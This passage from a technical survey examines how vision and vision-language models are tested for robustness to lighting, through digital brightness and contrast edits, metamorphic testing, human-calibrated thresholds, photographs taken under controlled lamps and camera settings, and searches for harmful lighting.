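| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 57% | 71% | 62% | 89% |

ResNet-50's scores convert to ordinary error rates of about 32% on brightened images and 61% on images with reduced contrast. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, its relative score was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks and that better accuracy explained most of the apparent progress; brightness was the clearest exception.

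"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" includes a rule against training on the corruptions in its ImageNet-C test. Colour jitter comes close to breaking this rule because it varies brightness and contrast during training, and the test alters both.

### Current vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the same approach to nine open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects. Removing the images lowered the models' scores by 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision.

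The benchmark has 49 kinds of edit, most of them at three strengths. Its "brightness" edit darkens the image by multiplying the pixel values by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, whereas the ImageNet-C corruption of the same name brightens it. Even within one benchmark, severity level 3 can mean very different amounts of distortion for two corruptions, as Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They measured the ImageNet-C levels with standard measures of image difference and found that the steps between levels were uneven.

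The average losses on MMBench show how little darkening mattered:

| Edit | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Darkening to 70% or 30% | None (a gain of 0.1 to 0.2) |
| Darkening to 10% | 1.6 |
| Converting to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Mild glass blur, as if through frosted glass | 8.1 |
| Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative | 10.1 |
| Flipping the image upside down | 10.3 |
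| Strong upsampling (resizing with interpolated pixels) | 26.3 to 33.9, depending on the model |

Saxena and colleagues give no separate figure for contrast, but changing it is not among the five most harmful edits for any of the nine models on either set of questions. They suggest that the models tolerate such changes because their image encoders cut a picture into small patches. Darkening keeps the arrangement of detail within each patch, while blurring and resizing disturb it.

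Inverting an image's colours leaves every edge in place but swaps light and dark. Moving a lamp to the other side of a roof also swaps them, at least locally, but darkening an image never does. The loss in performance from inversion is therefore relevant to changes in the direction of the light, while the small loss from darkening may not carry over to them.

The average also hides some changed answers. Strong darkening turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 2.5% of questions for the largest Qwen model and 6.6% for Gemma. Some wrong answers became right at the same time, which kept the net loss small. (An appendix table gives the Qwen family an average loss of 4.0 points from strong darkening. This conflicts with the paper's own flip rates, which average about 3%, since accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of answers that go from right to wrong.)

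Saxena and colleagues also computed the ImageNet-C error score, using Gemma instead of AlexNet as the reference model. The largest Qwen model scored 62% on a group of ten colour and tone edits that includes brightness and contrast. On unedited images, its error rate was 9.3%, which is 63% of Gemma's 14.7%, so the score almost entirely reflects the difference in ordinary accuracy. The 62% can't be compared with ResNet-50's 57%, because the reference model, the task and the edits all differ.

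### Testing without labels

Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, checks a relation between several outputs when the correct output is not known in advance. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program p that adds two numbers. Whatever the right sum is, p(a, b) should equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0). For a vision model, the relation is invariance, checked on one pair of images at a time. The model's answer should stay the same after an edit that does not change what the picture shows.

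ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion to ImageNet-C, contains sequences of more than 30 frames. In the brightness sequences, the brightness changes slightly from each frame to the next. ResNet-50's prediction changed between neighbouring frames about 3% of the time, or nearly once per sequence.

Steering a car requires some tolerance, because slightly different angles can be equally safe. *DeepRoad* (2018) counts an inconsistency whenever

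|f(x) − f(τ(x))| > ε

where f(x) is the steering angle for image x, τ is an edit that changes the weather, and ε is the permitted difference. No label appears in the formula, so any footage from a dashboard camera can serve as test material. As with any consistency measure, though, a model that steers into the ditch both before and after the edit passes.

Tian and colleagues avoided this by using the labels again. They compared the model's steering angle for the edited image with the angle a human driver had chosen for the original, and reported an error if the squared difference was more than λ times the model's mean squared error on unedited images. They tested three high-ranking models from a self-driving contest held by the education company Udacity. They changed brightness by adding 10 to 100 levels to every pixel, and contrast by multiplying every pixel by 1.2 to 3.0.

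With λ set to 5, seven kinds of simple edit produced 330 errors. Brightness caused 144 of them, more than any other edit, and contrast caused 43. The model Chauffeur made 97 of the brightness errors, Epoch made 32, and Rambo made 15. Rambo may have done best because its input is the difference between successive video frames, and subtraction cancels a constant added to all of them. That would not explain why it made no contrast errors, since multiplying the frames by a constant also multiplies their differences.

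These totals depend heavily on the chosen tolerance, λ. The count for simple edits falls from 23,391 at a λ of 1 to 3 at a λ of 10. If the error that Tian and colleagues give for Chauffeur is taken at face value, a λ of 5 allows a miss of about 14 degrees on a car whose steering angle never exceeds 25. They also left out any edit setting that raised a model's average error too far, in order to exclude edits such as large rotations, which change the correct angle. But brightening an image does not change the correct angle, so the filter may have removed the worst brightness failures. When they checked the 330 cases by eye, they judged 27 to be false alarms.

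More recent tools automate other parts of the process. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive metamorphic relations from written traffic rules, and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) creates the altered scenes with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A generator can produce a far more convincing night scene than multiplying pixel values can, but it may also redraw the road, which may change the correct answer. AutoMT therefore checks that the visible change is the intended one.

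### Setting a pass mark

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), a study of how well ChatGPT writes such relations, ChatGPT proposed a typical one: altering the brightness should not significantly change the detected objects. A tester still has to decide how strong the alteration may be and how much change is significant. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human decisions as the standard. If an edit does not affect them, it should not affect the model's decisions either.

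They first needed a scale for the strength of an edit that did not depend on its settings, since the same added brightness can ruin a pale photograph and improve a dark one. They used

Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of how much of the original's visual information survives. Δ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognizable.

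About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and had to choose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight kinds of edit, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and edited images, collected five answers per image, and never showed anyone two versions of the same picture. They sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the value at which human performance became significantly worse. The model has to be reliable up to that threshold, under two kinds of requirement:

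- **Correctness-preservation:** the model's accuracy on the edited images must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the model must give an edited image the same answer as its original at least as often as it does when the edit is barely visible. This needs no labels, so it is a metamorphic relation with a range that comes from human data.

| Images | Edit | Threshold for correctness | Threshold for prediction |
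|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 (very small images) | Brightness | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (very small images) | Contrast | 0.63 | 0.86 |

People tolerated large changes in brightness. When contrast was altered in ImageNet images, their answers began to change at 0.28 but their accuracy didn't fall until 0.77, presumably because new correct answers offset new mistakes until then. On CIFAR-10 the two contrast thresholds are in the opposite order, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single value. The ImageNet-C brightness corruption extends beyond the range that people tolerated, so people would probably make some of the same mistakes as models on those images.

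Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met any of the requirements with 95% confidence. A model can fail even if its accuracy drops only slightly. Under brightness changes on ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy at spotting cars fell from 99.56% to 99.17%. To pass with 95% confidence, a model has to do better on edited images than on the originals, by a margin that depends on the statistical uncertainty. In their worked example, which uses added noise, the margin for ResNet-50 is about one percentage point. Its accuracy on the originals was already 99.5%, so it could not improve by that much.

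Hu and colleagues tested contrast only on the seven CIFAR-10 models, whose accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Models trained with AugMix, an augmentation method, lost the least. The weakest model's answer stayed the same for 88.8% of the images, below the required 99.1%. These results cover one easy task, deciding whether an image contains a car, and the human standard is low because people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The method would work for other tasks, but each would need a new experiment with people.

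### What the edits leave out

Results on digitally edited images poorly match results on photographs taken under real, controlled lighting. One likely reason is that the edits leave out many effects of real light. A brightness edit keeps every shadow in place, but when a real lamp moves, the shadow of a mug's handle moves across the mug and creates an edge in the image where the object has none. Highlights on shiny surfaces also move and can cover the lettering that identified the object.

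In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of ImageNet-C-style edits in general. Their benchmark, for models that guide robots, separates images that are too bright or too dark overall from those with local glare, highlights or shadows. On one set of questions, the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models fell from 51.0% on ordinary scenes to 35.5% on versions altered to imitate physical difficulties. The same family lost at most a few points when Saxena and colleagues darkened whole images. But the larger drop combines the effects of lighting, transparent materials, odd viewpoints and clutter, so it does not show how much lighting contributed.

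Digital darkening also leaves out the noise of a real dark photograph. Under the simple gamma curve, a stored value falls to a tenth when the light falls to about 1/160, so a pixel that had collected 10,000 photons would collect about 63. Photons arrive at random, and their count typically varies by its square root, so the noise would rise from 1% of the signal to about 13%. Multiplying the stored values of a daylight photograph by 0.1 shrinks signal and noise together, which leaves the picture almost as clean as before.

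ImageNet-C includes this kind of noise, called shot noise, but never combines it with a change in brightness. Shot noise was much more harmful than the brightness change. ResNet-50 misclassified about 73% of the images with shot noise, compared with 32% of the brightened ones. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's MMBench score by 12.9 points, several times the average loss from strong darkening.

Editing an image cannot restore detail that the file has already lost to clipping. Darkening an indoor photograph turns a clipped window into a flat grey rectangle, whereas a camera with a shorter exposure would have recorded the street outside. Brightening the photograph reveals no detail in corners that the file stores as pure black. Auto exposure also counteracts real changes of light, so a working camera might rarely produce the uniformly dark picture used in the test.

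## Testing with photographs taken under controlled light

Researchers photograph real scenes under lamps they control to capture the shadows, noise and camera responses that digital edits leave out. They keep the object and camera still, change the lighting in a known way, and check whether the model's output changes. Early collections suppressed the camera's response to light as far as possible. In more recent tests, which include this response, the camera's settings affect accuracy far more than the lamps do.

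### Faces and objects under many lamps

Changing only the light is difficult when photographing a person, who may move or blink between shots. To create the Yale Face Database B, Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman built a dome with 64 flashes and photographed each pose under each flash in turn, taking about two seconds per pose (*From Few to Many*). The database covers ten people in nine poses. *The Extended Yale Face Database B*, from UC San Diego, contains 16,128 images of 28 people, also in nine poses and under 64 lighting conditions.

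Georghiades and colleagues gave several recognition methods seven photographs of each person, all with the light nearly in front of the face, then tested them on photographs with the light farther from the camera. As in the face test described earlier, matching pixel values worked when the light was near the camera but failed at oblique angles. With the light 50 to 77 degrees from the camera's line of sight, pixel matching misidentified 73.6% of the photographs, compared with the 90% expected from guessing among ten people.

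The researchers rescaled every photograph to the same average brightness and contrast before the comparison. This made the method invariant to intensity, apart from clipping, but it still failed on nearly three-quarters of the photographs taken under the most oblique light.

Sim, Baker and Bsat (2002), in *The CMU Pose, Illumination, and Expression (PIE) Database*, photographed more people but under fewer lights. Their collection has over 40,000 images of 68 people, with 43 lighting conditions, 13 poses and four expressions. A tester can therefore compare the effect of changing the lighting with that of changing the expression, as Adini and colleagues had done.

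For *The Amsterdam Library of Object Images* (2005), Geusebroek, Burghouts and Smeulders photographed 1,000 objects on a turntable in front of an arch with five halogen lamps. They turned each object to face three cameras in turn, which kept the view the same but shifted the lamps by 15 or 30 degrees relative to the object. Using eight combinations of lamps with each camera gave 24 lighting conditions. They also dimmed the lamps to get 12 colours of light, because a halogen lamp becomes redder as its voltage falls. The cameras' white balance stayed fixed, so the red tint remained in the photographs.

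A dimmed lamp also gives less light, but Geusebroek and colleagues deliberately removed this effect. For each lighting condition, they photographed a grey board and adjusted the shutter time until the average brightness was within 2% of a set level. Their library therefore varies the direction and colour of the light but not the overall brightness of the image. The colour descriptor tests described earlier used these photographs, so the intensity changes in those tests had to be made digitally.

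For *iLab-20M*, Borji, Izadi and Itti took almost 22 million photographs of 704 toy vehicles, enough to train neural networks. They lit each toy with four LED lamps together or with one at a time, which makes five lighting conditions. They turned off auto exposure and automatic white balance, but when only one lamp was on, they raised the manual exposure setting from 125 to 450. This increase, a factor of 3.6, roughly made up for the loss of three lamps out of four, so intensity again stayed nearly constant.

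They then tested what information about the lighting AlexNet's internal features contain. A simple classifier given only these features identified which of the five lighting conditions applied with 100% accuracy, the camera position with 77%, and the rotation of the turntable with 62%. The network's features also separated seven types of vehicle with about 92% accuracy, or 99.9% after further training on the toys. The network could therefore classify the objects almost perfectly even though its features were far from invariant to lighting.

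These collections are easy to interpret because their exposure is fixed, but most cameras in use do not keep exposure fixed. Keller and Lohan (2020), in *On the Illumination Influence for Object Learning on Robot Companions*, note that a robot's camera may adjust its gain automatically when the light changes. This adjustment alters the image non-linearly and can be impossible to switch off. They used digital edits in their study partly because real cameras make such effects hard to separate.

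### ImageNet-ES

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, included the camera in the test. They selected 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, ten from each of 200 categories, and showed them one at a time on a large screen in an otherwise completely dark room. A camera photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on and again with them off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES (for "environment and sensor"), has 202,000 captures.

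Baek and colleagues photographed the pictures both with auto exposure and with fixed combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. Because the auto-exposure settings could vary between shots, they took five of these shots of each picture under each lighting condition. Half of the source pictures, with 64 fixed combinations, are for developing models. The other half, with 27 combinations, are for testing, and all the scores below come from this half.

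| | Values in the test half |
|---|---|
| Source pictures | 1,000 |
| Ceiling lamps | On, off |
| ISO | 250, 2,000, 16,000 |
| Shutter time | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1,000 second |
| Aperture | f/5, f/9, f/16 |
| Captures at fixed settings | 54,000 |
| Captures with auto exposure | 10,000 |

The ISO values in these settings differ by a factor of 64, the shutter times by 250 and the light admitted by the apertures by about 10, so the recorded signal is about 160,000 times stronger at the brightest setting than at the darkest. Even a good sensor distinguishes only about 16,000 levels, so a patch just short of clipping at the brightest setting would be recorded as black at the darkest.

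In ordinary photography, these three controls can affect more than brightness, since a wide aperture blurs the background and a slow shutter blurs anything that moves. This part of ImageNet-ES uses photographs of a flat, motionless screen, so there is little blur of either kind, and photographs taken at the 27 settings differ mainly in brightness, noise and clipping. It is therefore close to a test of intensity invariance, except that a real sensor also loses some information to noise and clipping.

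The models include EfficientNet, a family of small networks; SwinV2, which uses the newer transformer design; and OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images. A second version of ResNet-50 was trained on more images and on digitally altered copies.

| Model | Original images | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
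| ResNet-50, altered training images | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, largest | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Under auto exposure, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 32.2%, while that of the largest DINOv2 model fell from 94.7% to 84.3%. The DINOv2 model was much more robust, but its error rate still nearly tripled, from 5.3% to 15.7%.

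Accuracy on the original images did not reliably predict accuracy on the captures. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed by less than a point on the originals but by 21 points under auto exposure. EfficientNet-B3, with 12 million parameters, did slightly better under auto exposure than SwinV2-B, which has 88 million and was clearly more accurate on the originals. In early results on ImageNet-C, by contrast, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that better ordinary accuracy explained most of the apparent gains in robustness. Success on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee success on ImageNet-ES either. In a fine-tuning experiment, digital alterations that raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C slightly lowered its score on ImageNet-ES.

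For eight of the 11 models that Baek and colleagues tested, auto exposure gave lower accuracy than the average fixed setting, even though some of the fixed settings are plainly unsuitable. Baek and colleagues note that manufacturers tune auto exposure for human viewers, not for models. The room may also have contributed. The camera set its exposure with the screen's surroundings in view, and the photographs were cropped to the picture on the screen only afterwards. A camera that balances a bright screen against a dark room tends to overexpose the screen. This could explain why ResNet-50 was less accurate with the lamps off, when the surroundings were darkest.

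### Separating the lamps from the camera

ResNet-50 lost 54.1 points between the original images and the auto-exposure captures. It lost only 6.2 points at the best fixed setting, so showing a picture on a screen and photographing it again causes little of the loss. The remaining 47.9 points are the difference between the best fixed setting and auto-exposure. For the largest DINOv2 model, recapturing the picture accounts for 0.5 points and the choice of setting for 9.9.

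The lamps made a much smaller difference. Baek and colleagues compared accuracy with the lamps on and off for four models, and under auto exposure it changed by between 2.4 and 4.4 points. For ResNet-50, they also give the accuracy for the five best and the five worst of the 27 fixed settings:

| ResNet-50 | Lamps on | Lamps off | Change when the lamps go off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 34.4% | 30.0% | −4.4 points |
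| Five best settings | 79.0% | 78.5% | −0.5 points |
| Five worst settings | 4.5% | 6.2% | +1.7 points |

Accuracy was more than 70 points higher at the best settings than at the worst, whether the lamps were on or off. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by less than 5 points in each row, although the five best settings may differ between lamps on and lamps off.

The lamps could have a larger effect when the camera setting stayed the same. The largest change at any single setting was 11.7 points for ResNet-50 and 18.2 points for the most affected model. That same model changed least under auto exposure, by 2.4 points. Auto exposure may have compensated for part of the change in light before the image reached the model. But 18.2 is the largest of 27 differences, so the typical effect of the lamps at a fixed setting must be smaller.

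The experiment does not show that cameras generally matter more than lighting, because it varied the camera settings over a factor of 160,000 but only switched the lamps on or off. A screen also produces its own light, so switching off the lamps does not darken the picture, whereas a mug on a table would have turned black. Switching them off mainly removes the lamplight that the screen reflects, which is an offset in the diagonal-offset model.

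### Printed pictures under six lighting conditions

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the screen with prints. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC, which they chose partly because it produces few reflections, and fixed each print to a board 28 centimetres from the camera. Two lamps, one on the left and one on the right, gave six lighting conditions that differed in strength and direction. Baek and colleagues left out the condition with both lamps off because those photographs were black. They used the same 27 fixed settings and five auto-exposure shots as before, which gave the new collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, 192,000 captures.

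| Model | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | One setting shared by all models | Correct at one or more settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.6% | 12.0% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-50, altered training images | 36.2% | 23.6% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.9% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 69.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 33.6% | 21.4% | 57.2% | 75.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 30.8% | 18.5% | 53.6% | 74.6% |
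| OpenCLIP, largest | 45.5% | 29.3% | 74.6% | 87.9% |
| DINOv2, largest | 62.8% | 35.3% | 82.5% | 92.8% |

Every model did much worse than on the screen. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy under auto exposure fell from 59.8% to 34.2%. Even the largest DINOv2 model, which had kept most of its accuracy on ImageNet-ES, misclassified more than a third of the photographs.

The change from screen to print altered several things at once, so this drop cannot be attributed to the extra lighting conditions alone. Prints reflect light instead of producing it, ink reproduces colours differently from a screen, and the camera was in a new position. Comparing scores between lighting conditions isolates the effect of the lamps, and Baek and colleagues report separate scores for three of the six conditions, using ResNet-50 with altered training images. When software chose the camera setting for each picture,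 accuracy stayed between 63.9% and 66.5%. Under auto exposure, or at a fixed setting that suited human viewers, it ranged from 20% to 48.6%. Good exposure removed most of the differences between lighting conditions, as it had in the screen test.

The average over the 27 settings fell even further, from 65.6% on the screen to 21.4% on the prints. Short exposures probably caused much of the drop. A shutter time of 1/1,000 second works for a glowing screen, but in that room it recorded almost nothing from the plastic prints. Baek and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a smaller network, with one setting chosen at random from the nine that use this shutter time. It correctly named 42.5% of the pictures on the screen but only 0.6% of the prints, about the same as guessing among 200 categories.

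The newest models in both studies, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, date from about 2023. Their scores are best read as results for that generation, since the vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested with digital edits are about two years newer. Within that generation, scores fell the least for models trained on the largest and most varied image collections. If this pattern has continued, current models should do better, but they would need to improve a lot to close the gap on prints.

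### Captures that nobody could recognise

A model should not lose credit for failing to recognise an object in a completely black photograph. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some ImageNet-ES captures have lost essential visual features. They removed the most distorted captures from the training images, but the average over the 27 test settings includes every setting, however dark or bright. That average therefore depends on how many unusable settings they included. Adding a tenth setting, with a shutter time of 1/1,000 second, to the tests on prints would probably have lowered every model's average, even though the models were the same.

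The auto-exposure scores have less of this problem. According to Baek and colleagues, auto exposure produced pictures of consistent quality for human viewers in all six lighting conditions. ResNet-50's score of 17.6% on these pictures is therefore mostly due to failures of the model rather than missing information. The last column of the table supports this. For 92.8% of the combinations of picture and lighting condition, the largest DINOv2 model recognised the capture from at least one camera setting, so the information could usually reach the sensor.

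Some of the captures that models recognised best were so bright or dark that a person would struggle to see what they showed, and models failed on some that looked clear. Both studies rely on examples to compare models with people. An experiment like that of Hu and colleagues, in which people classify the same captures, would show which failures to count against a model.

Flagging captures that a model can't recognise could also help. Baek and colleagues tested five methods for flagging images unlike those a model was trained on, across the 54 combinations of lamps and camera settings. A simple older method, which uses the model's confidence in its answer, was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. ViM, a newer method that is better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object, failed to flag many captures that the model got wrong, especially at settings where accuracy was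 close to zero. A method built to detect unfamiliar objects may therefore fail to flag a familiar object that the model gets wrong in bad light.

### The choice of the best setting

The "best setting" scores on ImageNet-ES overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because Baek and colleagues chose the setting after seeing the results on the test pictures. But luck alone is unlikely to have added much. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 pictures, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so choosing the highest of 27 scores might add a few points but not 30.

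A larger problem is that the best setting for one model on one screen may not suit other models or scenes. In the 2025 study, Baek and colleagues looked for the setting with the highest average accuracy across all 12 models and both collections. ResNet-50 scored 49.5% on the screen at this shared setting, compared with 80.1% at its own best setting and 50.4% at a randomly chosen one. The shared setting was chosen on the test data, so even 49.5% is not a fair estimate for a new scene. Choosing a setting separately for each picture avoids the need for one that suits every model and scene, provided the camera can do it without knowing the right answer.

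The scores for "correct at one or more settings" need similar caution. Adding a setting can raise such a score but never lower it, the reverse of worst-case accuracy. On the screen, ResNet-50 was right at one or more of the 27 settings for 92.4% of the pictures, more than the 86.0% it scored on the originals in the same study. The score was higher because the model had 27 chances to be right on each picture instead of one, not because the captures were better than the originals.

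### Invariance on a flat surface

Pictures on screens and prints have no three-dimensional shading. In a picture of a mug, the handle's shadow is part of the image, so it stays where it is when a lamp in the room moves. Moving the lamp makes a print brighter or darker, perhaps unevenly, but it doesn't reveal the mug's relief or move a highlight across it. Baek and colleagues list this limitation and suggest using real objects or printed photographs. Prints solve only half of the problem, because they reflect the room's light but are still flat.

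A model could therefore get a perfect score on both collections and still fail when a lamp moves around a real object. The older collections cover that case, but they keep image brightness nearly constant. Neither kind of test replaces the other, and a thorough test would use photographs of solid objects taken under moving lamps with the camera's auto exposure on.

The two ImageNet-ES studies also used one type of camera, with its own sensor and tone curve, in a small dark room. Another camera might expose the same scenes differently, so the large losses under auto exposure may not carry over to phone or car cameras.

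These averages set only loose limits on worst-case accuracy. For the largest DINOv2 model under auto exposure, worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 68.6% to 84.3% across the two lighting conditions used with the screen, and from zero to 62.8% across the six used with the prints.

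## Searching for the lighting that breaks a model

A lamp can stand anywhere in a room and shine in any colour, so a test with two or six lighting conditions leaves out nearly all the possibilities. Testing random conditions gives a better estimate of average accuracy but can still miss rare failures. If 1% of lamp positions make a model mistake a mug for a bowl, a test of 100 random positions has a 37% chance of missing them all. Even if the test includes one, average accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Yet a robot that works under a fixed lamp in one of those positions would make the mistake every time.

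Averaging over scenes can hide failures too. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) simulated 92 everyday objects in a kitchen and changed one property at a time, such as an object's size or angle. They measured the share of a model's correct answers that stayed correct after the change, which separates the effect of the change from the model's general accuracy. They lit the scenes in 27 ways, from dark to oversaturated, but averaged the results over all of them. A model that failed only in the darkest lighting would therefore look just slightly worse overall.

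### How a search works

A search starts by describing the scene with a list of numbers, θ, such as a lamp's position, colour and strength. A renderer R turns these numbers into an image, and the model F turns the image into an answer. The search then looks for the θ that maximises

error( F(R(θ)), y )

where y is the correct answer. After each attempt it adjusts the numbers and renders the scene again. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) uses a set-up of this kind, in which θ can also include the weather and the time of day. With a differentiable renderer, the search can calculate how a small change in each number would affect the error and move in the direction that raises it fastest. Otherwise it can try many settings and concentrate on the neighbourhood of the most harmful ones.

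One wrong answer shows that a model can fail, but a search that finds no failures proves little, because a longer search might have found one. A search therefore gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. This limit also depends on the range of lighting allowed, since every model fails if the search can switch the lamp off.

### Failures inside the training range

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for failures under the kinds of lighting that a model had trained on. They took 440 digital 3D objects in 11 categories from the ShapeNet library and rendered each one 1,000 times. Ten numbers described the camera. Each scene had one to four lights, and 11 numbers described each light: three for its position, three for the point it faced, two for its size and three for the strength of its red, green and blue.

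Madan and colleagues drew all these numbers at random from the same fixed ranges for training and testing. Every object had the same plain material and background, so the networks had to rely on shape and shading. They also rescaled each image to the same average brightness and contrast, so failures must come mostly from the direction, colour and size of the lights, not from their overall strength.

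CMA-Search began with an image that the network classified correctly. In each round, it rendered images under slightly different light settings, then clustered the next batch around the settings that most reduced the network's confidence in the right category. It stopped when the network made a mistake or after 15 rounds, and it stayed within the training range throughout. Madan and colleagues ran it separately on the lights and on the camera.

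| Network | Accuracy on random test images | Failures found by changing the lights | Failures found by changing the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 42% | 71% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 36% | 58% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 40% | 45% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 25% | 53% |
| ViT | 58% | 65% | 85% |
| DeiT | 63% | 51% | 85% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 55% | 86% |

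The last two columns cover only images that the network had classified correctly before the lights were changed. For ResNet-18, the search found nearby lighting that caused a failure for 42% of these images. If that rate holds for all its correct answers, its accuracy would fall from 75% to about 44% under the worst nearby lighting. The three transformers (ViT and the two versions of DeiT) did worst on every measure.

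Every network was more sensitive to the camera than to the lights. Successful changes to the camera averaged 1.2% to 2.3% of its range, compared with 4.5% to 7.0% for the lights. Each failure rate comes from 20 images, with the measurement repeated ten times, so the standard error is at least about three points. The difference between 25% and 65% is too large to be chance, unlike the one between 42% and 40%.

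Every failure lay inside the ranges used for training, so the common explanation, that the conditions were unlike those in the training data, can't fully explain these failures. The errors also didn't cluster in one region, such as upside-down views, that extra training images could have covered.

Madan and colleagues favour a different explanation. When many numbers describe an image, most images lie close to the true boundary between two categories, so a model that misplaces the boundary slightly makes errors near many of the images it classifies correctly. They demonstrated this with two well-separated groups of random points. Networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly, but the search found a failure near almost every one until the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 numbers per point increased the training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. Adding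 20,000 of these failures to 100,000 training points made no difference.

The evidence from images is less direct because Madan and colleagues could map the boundary between the groups of points, but not the boundary between two kinds of object. The networks also misclassified 18% to 42% of random test images, so an error close to a correct answer is less surprising than it was for the points.

An image can be within the training range and still be unlike any image the networks trained on. It takes 21 numbers to describe a scene with one light. Splitting each number's range in half gives about two million combinations, and the networks trained on only 1,000 images of each object. The experiment rules out the explanation that models fail because the light is outside their training range, but they may still fail on combinations far from any training image.

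### One spotlight against a robot arm

The networks in that experiment date from 2021 or earlier, but current robot models can also fail when the lighting changes. In July 2026, Watanabe and colleagues published FLARE, a search that aims one simulated spotlight at a robot's workspace. Six numbers describe the spotlight: three for its colour, and one each for its intensity, height and beam width. The search doesn't need access to the model's internals. It runs the robot, measures how far the arm strays from the path it takes under normal light, and adds a penalty if the task fails. After 300 trials, it keeps the most harmful setting.

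Watanabe and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The figures below are success rates, and each SmolVLA rate comes from 500 attempts.

| Task group | SmolVLA, normal light | SmolVLA, random spotlights | SmolVLA, optimised spotlight | OpenVLA, normal light | OpenVLA, optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 84.0% | 1.6% |
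| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 64.8% | 11.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 54.8% | 10.4% |

Most of the drop in SmolVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial did not require a search. Random spotlights lowered the rate by 65.8 points, and optimising the spotlight lowered it by the remaining 15.4, to zero. Averaging over random spotlights would therefore have exposed this weakness, but not the rare failures described at the start of this section. The search found a single lamp setting that made SmolVLA fail all 500 attempts, whereas the random test used a new setting for each attempt.

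The spotlights could be any colour, including saturated greens and purples that few workplaces would have. The 15.4% is an average over this range of lighting, so SmolVLA might do much better under ordinary lamps.

Shadows may also have contributed to the drop. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA without simulated shadows or reflections, but turned both on in every evaluation, including the one under normal light. The 81.2% already includes any harm from shadows under normal light, so turning them on cannot by itself explain the drop. But a spotlight casts different shadows, and Watanabe and colleagues did not test shadows or reflections separately, so how much they contributed is unknown. Unlike the failures in the ShapeNet experiment, these failures fit the explanation that models fail on unfamiliar conditions. The obvious remedy is to vary the light in training, which the same paper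 also tests.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

Instead of searching for a failure, formal verification tries to prove that none exists within a stated range. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the typical example of proving that a model classifies every slightly brighter or darker version of a particular dog picture as a dog. The range contains infinitely many brightness levels, so a proof has to cover all of them at once.

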